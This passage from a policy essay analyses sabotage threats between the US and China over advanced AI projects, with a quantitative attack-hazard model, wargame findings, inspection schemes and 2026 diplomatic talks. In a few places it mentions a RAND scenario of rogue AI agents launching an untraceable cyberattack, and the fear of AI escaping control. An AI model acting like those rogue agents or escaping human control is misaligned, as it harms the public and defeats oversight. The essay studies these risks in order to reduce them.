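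They see MAIM as a way to bring order to that situation. States would discuss which activities alarm them, begin with mild sabotage and escalate gradually, so that a rival had time to respond. Root gives this view some support, since in the simplest version of his game, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium even without any agreement to threaten it. If he is right, some risk of attack is unavoidable, and the only choice is between different patterns of that risk.

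Hendrycks and Khoja see another benefit in threatening a state determined to race, besides diverting its resources from research to hardening. If rivals single out an intelligence recursion for attack, the state has a reason to choose a less risky method.

Using a safer method could reduce the total risk, but not always. In the attack-hazard model, a method that starts out half as dangerous does not make a careful government's finished system any safer, because the government stops testing at the same accepted risk as before, about four months sooner. The shorter testing period helps by leaving less time for an attack, but this also makes the project more likely to finish. The safer method helps most when the developer would have done little testing anyway, or when the method is also slower.

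Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect sabotage threats to create new dangers. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, but neither could tell when the critical moment had come. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making a first strike the accepted response to a rival's progress.

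This argument concerns W, the risk of war, more than safety work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals under any policy. That is true, but a government that has promised to attack also has its reputation to protect, so when the evidence is unclear, it may find waiting harder than a government that has promised nothing.

Some of the fear behind the race may also be mistaken. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, restraint is worthwhile even without a threat. A threat could still discourage either country from cheating, but it could also convince a cautious government that its rival is preparing for a fight.

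### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks MAIM could work only if its supporters found better ways to observe AI progress. He says the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service, or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act.

Arnold doubts that counting chips and data centres is enough, because better algorithms can produce large gains without new buildings. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Chinese and American research is also spread over many laboratories. Spies who watch those laboratories can also steal from them, so even monitoring meant to keep the peace may look like an attempt to get ahead.

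Missed breakthroughs weaken a threat, while false alarms raise the hazard for everyone, including a government that has done nothing provocative. More testing would only expose that government to the hazard for longer. False alarms therefore bring back the model's fixed hazard, even if the rival sincerely intends to spare cautious projects.

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival believes superintelligence is near, and so decides to attack first. The targeted state might also spread false information to make its progress look slower, which would protect it for a while but make its later assurances harder to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja want transparency and inspections partly for this reason, and argue that states will accept them only under pressure, but the spiral could begin before any inspections take place.

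A threat may still deter even if it is somewhat ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no foreign cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said how large an attack would bring a nuclear response. This example is less helpful for safety work, because a country can avoid attacking a power grid altogether, but an AI developer that wants to avoid crossing an unclear threshold for sabotage has to give up ordinary research too.

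### Whether a standoff would form at all

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would behave as MAIM predicts. Governments today see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as abnormal, and each would have to reverse that view before the threat seemed natural. A government would also have to be very confident that its rival's AI was about to give the rival a decisive advantage. The targeted state could also threaten to retaliate. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might hesitate to sabotage an American project even with a cyberattack.

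If they are right, sabotage threats will stop few projects but can still do harm. A threat that governments half believe produces a small hazard, on the rising side of the hump, where it shortens safety work and rarely prevents a launch. Complete disbelief would avoid this, but the leaders of an expensive national project might not be willing to rely on a rival's restraint.

Delaney estimates probabilities for a version of the argument in his IAPS analysis. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance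 that the whole sequence happens.

Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, no sabotage causes a six-month delay. The backfire argument is strongest in some of these cases, because American leaders might still fear an attack and hurry to finish. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and he treats the three steps as largely independent even though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to resist.

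Delaney judges whether such a standoff would be desirable by comparing three possible outcomes, in which the United States and China fight a nuclear war, negotiate a long slowdown, or avoid sabotage while the United States races ahead alone. How good the slowdown would be depends on whether the extra time would let researchers solve alignment, and on how one values a future shared with China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some military strikes to get one, while someone who fears nuclear winter more would prioritize avoiding escalation.

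These three outcomes leave out a project that rushes to finish under threat, though Delaney allows that less extreme outcomes are possible. Including this case makes sabotage threats look worse, because it combines the safety problems of a race with some of the danger of war, without any slowdown.

### Whether faster development could make rivals calmer

Both sides of this debate usually assume that slower AI development is safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on that assumption. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She notes that similar uncertainty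 contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

Kreps would shorten that period. She also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a rival will interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid misunderstandings. Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes governments can see how well rivals' models perform and how much computing power their training uses. She admits that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

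The attack-hazard model suggests that openness matters more than speed. Cutting the capability work from 12 to 6 months at a 5 per cent attack hazard raises the risk from the project from 1.4 to 2.0 per cent, because more projects finish and they are no safer. If openness also cuts the hazard to 2 per cent, the risk returns to about 1.4 per cent and the chance of an attack falls from 69 to 35 per cent. Moving faster and more openly could therefore reduce the danger of war without making an AI accident more likely.

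Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the problem. Competition already leads companies to cut corners, and he expects the consequences to grow as militaries adopt AI. The editors add that competitive pressure may make governments less willing to be open, which is a difficulty for Kreps's view. A government that fears sabotage has even more reason to keep its AI work secret.

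James Fearon's chapter argues that AGI will not let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every missile fired in retaliation. Nobody could test such an operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. If governments accepted this, they would have less reason to attack a rival's AI project out of fear of conquest, though they would still have reason to fear an AI that escaped control.

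Fearon's argument may not reassure anyone, though. Like Mazarr, Karl Mueller warns in his contribution that a state could launch a preventive attack if it believed a rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence, even if that belief was false.

### What players do in simulated crises

No state has yet carried out a MAIM-style threat to stop a rival's advanced AI, so researchers have used games to see how people might behave. One of the longest-running games is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies over several years of imagined AI progress. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

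Cyberattacks were widespread in the games. Players also disrupted the supply of chips and other inputs, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations between the teams less stable. This resembles the moderate threat in the model, which stops too few projects to offset the haste it causes, though the games did not measure the hazard.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes findings from the developers of a game in which people play AI companies and governments. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The first finding supports the claim that AI companies in a race neglect safety, but these companies were already competing, so it doesn't show how much fear of an attack would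 add to that neglect. The second suggests that people playing a losing government do consider stopping the winner by force, contrary to the expectation that they would find it unthinkable.

RAND's exercises concern decisions inside the American government. In the Two Moonshots scenario, Predd and colleagues asked participants to advise on a response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the argument that the danger comes from beliefs about a decisive lead. It also suggests that officials rushing to respond to a rival might exclude the people whose job is to object, much as officials rushing to finish their own project might.

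In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents launched a massive cyberattack that the government could not trace. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants advising the president, and the need to identify the attackers emerged as a central concern, according to Predd and colleagues. Sabotage threats would make this kind of crisis more dangerous, because a country that had lost control of its own AI might blame the rival that had been threatening it and retaliate while the AI continued to spread.

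Even restraint can be hard to communicate. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private simulation of a crisis between the United States and China that he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The crisis was not about AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja's recommendation to escalate sabotage in small steps also relies on a rival reading such signals correctly.

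These results are better evidence of what people might do than of how often they would do it. Players who guess wrong don't put a real country at risk, and a game's designers decide how much players give up to do safety work and how well attacks work. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) discusses similar problems with games played by AI systems. Researchers often run a game only a few times, change several things at once and have no baseline for comparison.

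To test the hump better, researchers could give many teams the same AI project and vary only the monthly chance of an attack. They could then count the months each team spent on safety and see at what point the teams gave up. They could also offer some teams a settlement, because a team with nothing to gain from stopping would probably carry on at any level of threat.

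## Threats that reward safety instead of punishing it

In the attack-hazard model, a government cuts its testing because a month of testing exposes the project to the same risk of attack as a month spent making the AI more capable. If the government believed that its rival was much less likely to attack during verified safety work, testing would seem less risky. To create that belief, the rival would have to make a believable promise to hold back during such work, as well as a believable threat to attack otherwise.

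### Why a threat needs a promise

Coercive assurance is the promise, paired with a threat, not to punish a state that complies. Schelling explained the need for it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if he also understands "And if you stop I won't", because he has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. Schelling thought the promise was harder to convey when the threat was meant to make someone give ground, because a man who has moved back a mile can't be sure that the next demand won't be for another. A state that only wants to deter can offer its restraint so far as reassurance, but a state that wants a running AI project halted can't.

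In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, since a strong state can easily demand more later. They tested this in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who each read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

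A record of keeping the deal raised trust in China's promise by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and had no measurable effect on how seriously people took its threat. It also made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Military superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.4 points and lowered trust in the promise by about 0.2, so on balance it made people more willing to give in. The first result suggests that a state can become more trustworthy without looking weaker, though the respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and leaders might react differently.

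Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that what a state does to make its threat believable can make its promise not to punish compliance less believable, which he calls the assurance dilemma. He examines attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and finds several reasons why governments expect punishment even if they comply.

Sometimes a state is under pressure over several issues at once, and conceding on one may not end the pressure. South Africa faced sanctions over apartheid as well as pressure over its secret bomb programme, and its leaders concluded that giving up the bomb would bring no relief. A state that concedes may also still be attacked by a country outside the agreement. Israel was not a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and Pauly finds that Iran negotiated only once an Israeli attack no longer seemed likely.

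A government may also fear that complying will reveal something new and bring further demands. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes in the 1990s but tended to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American and British officials showed Libya what they had learned from the smuggling network that supplied its nuclear programme, so Muammar Qaddafi knew he would reveal little by confessing. He gave up the programme in 2003. Eight years later American and British air power helped topple him, which will make any similar promise harder to believe.

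One of Pauly's own cases shows that fear can work even when nobody offers reassurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 after the invasion of Iraq. But it gave up only part of the work and moved the rest underground or into activities it could more easily deny. The backfire argument predicts much the same response from a threatened AI project.

In Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. Assurances could matter more for AI, because a hurried project is dangerous even if no war follows.

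### Why the promise is harder to believe in AI

The United States and China also disagree about Taiwan, tariffs and chips. If China slowed its AI work to satisfy Washington, it might still be unable to buy the chips it wanted. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts warn that new American curbs on AI chips could strain the two countries' improved relations. When demands are entangled, Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each, so that a country that gives way on one gets relief even while the others remain in dispute.

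Hidden sabotage can also make it hard to know whether a rival has kept its promise. If China promises to leave an American project alone during safety testing and the project's cooling system then fails, the Americans may not be able to tell whether China broke its promise, Russia attacked, or a pump wore out.

Safety tests can also produce evidence against the project that runs them. They measure how dangerous a system is, so sharing the results may show a rival that the project is further ahead than the rival had thought. The rival could first show how much it already knew, as the Americans and British did with Libya, but doing so might expose its spies.

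The rival may also be racing a competitor. Suppose sabotage adds 5 percentage points to a project's monthly hazard and the chance that the competitor finishes first adds another 3. With the earlier invented values, the government would spend about 9 months on safety. A believable promise that cut the sabotage hazard to 1 per cent would add three months, bringing the total to 12. Without the competitor, the same promise would add more than eight months. A threatener that wants its rival to test thoroughly therefore has to slow its own project as well.

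### A lower hazard during safety work

Let the attack hazard be h1 per month during capability work and h2 during verified safety work. With T months of capability work and s months of safety work, the chance of finishing is

e^(−h1T) × e^(−h2s)

The first factor doesn't contain s. It lowers the value of the project by the same proportion however long the government tests, so it cannot affect the best amount of testing. The earlier formula for safety time still holds, with h2 in place of h:

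s = k × ln[(1 + L) × p0 × (1 + h2k) / (h2k)]

The table assumes 12 months of capability work and the same values as before (k = 6, L = 4 and p0 = 0.3). In the last two rows, the rival keeps its promise but the government doesn't fully believe it.

| Hazard in capability work | Hazard in safety work | Safety time | Chance of finishing | Risk from a finished system | Chance of finishing and causing a catastrophe |
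|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11.2 months | 31% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 1% | 19.7 months | 45% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 1% | 19.7 months | 31% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1%, but the government expects 3% | 13.7 months | 48% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1%, but the government expects 5% | 11.2 months | 49% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

If the rival cuts the hazard to 1 per cent only during safety work, the government tests for as long as it would if the hazard were 1 per cent throughout, and the chance that the project ends in catastrophe falls by almost two thirds.

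But the project also finishes more often, which matters to a rival that fears domination as well as accidents. The chance that the government gets a working, controlled system rises from 30 to 45 per cent. On these figures, the rival gains from the promise only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 16 times as bad as the government's success.

The rival can avoid that drawback by moving the hazard from the testing months to the earlier ones. In the third row, it raises the hazard during capability work to 8 per cent, which brings the chance of finishing back to 31 per cent. The chance of an attack is then the same as under the plain threat, but the chance of a catastrophe is about a quarter as high. The government is better off too, because whatever it finishes is safer.

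In the last two rows, the government doubts the rival's promise. If it expects a 3 per cent hazard during testing, the total risk is no lower than under the plain threat. If it doesn't believe the promise at all, the risk rises to 2.3 per cent, because more projects finish with no extra testing. A rival that decides to spare safety work without telling the government can therefore make a catastrophe more likely. The assurance dilemma is most severe in the third row, because the rival has to threaten more harshly before testing and still persuade the government that it will hold back afterwards.

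### Red lines on conduct

A red line based on capability cannot reward testing, because a tested system is as capable as an untested one. Once a project has crossed the line, it remains at risk of attack throughout its safety work. If the red line is based on conduct, the government can escape that risk by changing how it runs the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line of this kind, an intelligence recursion. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little to guide anyone, but they think regular talks between governments could clarify a line that starts out vague. They also note that laws requiring "reasonable" behaviour still constrain people.

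To enforce this line, a rival has to know who directs the research, which it can't tell from the number of chips. A laboratory could also keep people in the process only for show. Inspectors could catch the crudest version by comparing the number of approvals with the time reviewers had. If 20 people approve 10,000 changes in an eight-hour day, each change gets less than a minute of one person's attention. Inspectors would have a harder time detecting staff who read everything but no longer understand it well enough to object.

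The threatener has a fairly good reason to keep its promise to spare supervised research while that research stays slow, because it gives up little by doing so. If supervised research became fast enough to make the rival dominant anyway, threatening only unsupervised research would no longer protect the threatener from what it fears most, and the rival could rely on the promise much less.

### Immunity for inspected sites

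A rival could promise not to attack any site where inspectors had confirmed that only safety work was going on. A developer could cheat by presenting capability work as safety work. This would be hard to detect because the two use the same chips and often the same methods, and some safety improvements, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also make it a better product.

Inspectors could limit the project's computing power during the safety phase so that they don't have to judge the purpose of each experiment. If the project could use 5 per cent of its chips and spent all 19.7 months cheating, it would do about one month's worth of capability work at full scale. With 20 per cent, the share of computing power OpenAI once promised its alignment team, it could do about four months' worth. The limit would not stop a researcher from discovering a better algorithm on a few chips,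 and it might slow some useful safety research.

In the model, cheating does more harm to a rival that fears domination than to one that fears an accident. If the government disguises 6 of its 12 months of capability work as safety work, its chance of finishing rises from 45 to 57 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. Even if it disguises all 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.8 per cent, well below the 1.4 per cent under the plain threat. This assumes that the government goes on to do the real safety work.

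India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every January. But past attacks give governments some reason to doubt a promise of immunity. Iraq's Osirak reactor was open to international inspectors when Israel destroyed it, and the bombing of Iran in June 2025 began on the day inspectors were due at a new plant. Israel had not promised either country immunity, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that inspections did not protect those sites.

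The promise would be more believable if some inspectors came from the threatening state and lived near the site. An attack would then endanger that state's own citizens, and recalling them first would warn the targeted state.

### Stopping the clock

When a threat has a deadline, such as a demand that a project shut down within a year, each month of safety testing uses up a month the project might have spent trying to finish. The rival could avoid discouraging testing by pausing the countdown when the project begins a declared testing period and restarting it when training resumes.

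The rival would need to know that large-scale training had stopped. It could partly check this from outside, because an idle cluster draws much less power than a busy one. But the project might keep training a copy of the model elsewhere, or use the halt to spread its weights across more sites and strengthen its defences. The agreement would therefore need some way to check other large sites, and a maximum length for each halt.

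This promise is easier to keep than a general immunity because the threatener loses little by waiting while a project is paused. It gets harder to keep as the tests near their end, because the threatener knows that a finished system may soon follow.

### Graduated steps

MAIM's supporters already want states to begin with mild sabotage and escalate gradually. To reward safety, a threatener would also have to scale back its sabotage as a project met its demands. It could lift one measure when inspectors confirmed that the project had a working shutdown procedure, and another when outside evaluators had finished their tests. Tying each measure to a single demand would keep the demands separate. Each kept promise would also add to the kind of record that Cebul and colleagues found to be persuasive.

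Hendrycks and Khoja see early escalation as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. Easing the pressure could also send a message, but only if the targeted state can see it. A government cannot tell whether hackers have left its network or just become quieter, and the attacker could claim to have removed its malware while leaving a copy behind. Open measures, such as restrictions on chip sales, work better for this because both sides can see when they begin and end.

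The targeted state can cheat too, by completing the easy safety steps and putting off the demanding ones. The threatener should therefore save its most valuable concessions for the safety work that takes longest.

### A joint off-switch

A joint off-switch would let either government halt the largest AI projects in both countries without destroying anything. In one version, the chips would need regular permission from both governments to keep running.

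A pause discourages testing far less than an attack does, because the project survives it. If the government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a six-month pause reduces the project's value by about 2.5 per cent. A 5 per cent monthly chance of such a pause affects the time spent on safety about as much as a 0.12 per cent monthly chance of an attack, if nobody overtakes the project during the pause.

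Both governments would have to know that every large cluster was connected to the switch. Hidden chips, or older chips without the necessary hardware, would defeat it. A government could also use the switch to gain time for a secret project. Halting both countries' known projects at once makes this less tempting, because the government that pressed the switch would lose work too. A saboteur might capture the switch. Each government would also worry that the other could use it in a crisis to turn off AI systems that its own economy or armed forces depended on.

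### Pledges not to attack

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes giving up the threat altogether. Under Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States could make the promise part of its official doctrine. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the strategy is resilience, which includes protecting AI sites from attack and preparing society for AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

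Pauly distinguishes coercive assurance, which is a promise to spare a state that complies, from a general attempt to show that one means no harm. Mazarr's promise is of the second kind, because it makes no demand. The targeted state doesn't have to prove that its work is safe, so it doesn't need to disguise capability work.

Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not remove the two countries' fears, because they trust each other too little. He sees the promises as a basis for further steps, such as working together to keep AI-designed biological weapons from terrorists. Resilience makes the promises easier to believe, because a rival gains less by breaking them if its attack would fail or bring retaliation. The attacked state would notice a missile strike, but a rival could break a promise not to tamper with training data and go undetected for months.

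In the model, the best case for Mazarr's strategy is a low hazard throughout the project. A careful government would then finish 73 per cent of the time, with a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. This is safer than a plain 5 per cent threat but slightly more dangerous than a believable promise limited to safety work. The strategy is much less effective against a government that does no safety work, because nothing would stop it from finishing its project.

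Two parts of the strategy also conflict. Mazarr wants transparency, with each country trying to learn everything about the other's AI projects, but he also lists hiding and dispersing AI sites among the ways to make them resilient.

### Verification in 2026

All of these arrangements except a plain pledge depend on checking what a project is doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, draws lessons for checking AI from nuclear arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might be spies. The two sides never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

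Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The difference would matter for AI too. If a forbidden training run left evidence for one month, three randomly timed inspections a year would have a 23 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 46 per cent chance. Neither chance would be high enough for a government that thought one missed run could decide the contest.

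Daley illustrates the problem with a hypothetical treaty that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Cryptographic proofs might also show how chips had been used without disclosing the training method. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would have to take part.

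Such a treaty would give warning without limiting what either country could build. Daley thinks the two countries might accept it if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country did expect that, it would gain from surprise and have little reason to join. His example assumes that a bargain acceptable to both countries exists, and he says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

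Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, he explains that giving inspectors access can prove compliance but also reveal weaknesses that an enemy might exploit later. Hiding the sensitive details leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but also helps them work out secrets from the records.

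A threat that rewards safety requires more information than Daley's treaty would provide. Declaring a training run reveals its size, but a rival can lower the risk of sabotage during safety work only if it knows what the computing power is for, or at least that the project has kept to a strict limit. Records that show this could help a saboteur choose a target, so inspectors might need to report only whether a project had complied and leave the details at the site.

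### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but on a much smaller scale. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, their delegations discussed limits on the use of the most powerful models and a protocol to keep those models from criminals and other non-state groups. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that it was of the utmost importance for the United States to keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

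On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Leaving them out kept the dispute over chips from blocking talks about AI incidents, which is roughly what Pauly advises, but it also left a major Chinese grievance unaddressed. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials described the discussion, held as part of trade talks, as the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

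Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments needed a habit of talking before a crisis. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

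Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). China's public summary did not list those subjects. Neither government had said who would staff the alert channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without such rules, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

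The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't protect an AI project that stops to test its model.

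These public accounts mention no promise to spare each other's AI projects from sabotage. A practical first step would be for each side to promise not to treat a message on the alert channel as proof that the other had crossed a red line, so that fear of an attack wouldn't keep a government from reporting an accident. This promise would require no inspectors. Each time a government reported an incident without being punished for it, both sides would have a little more reason to believe the next promise.
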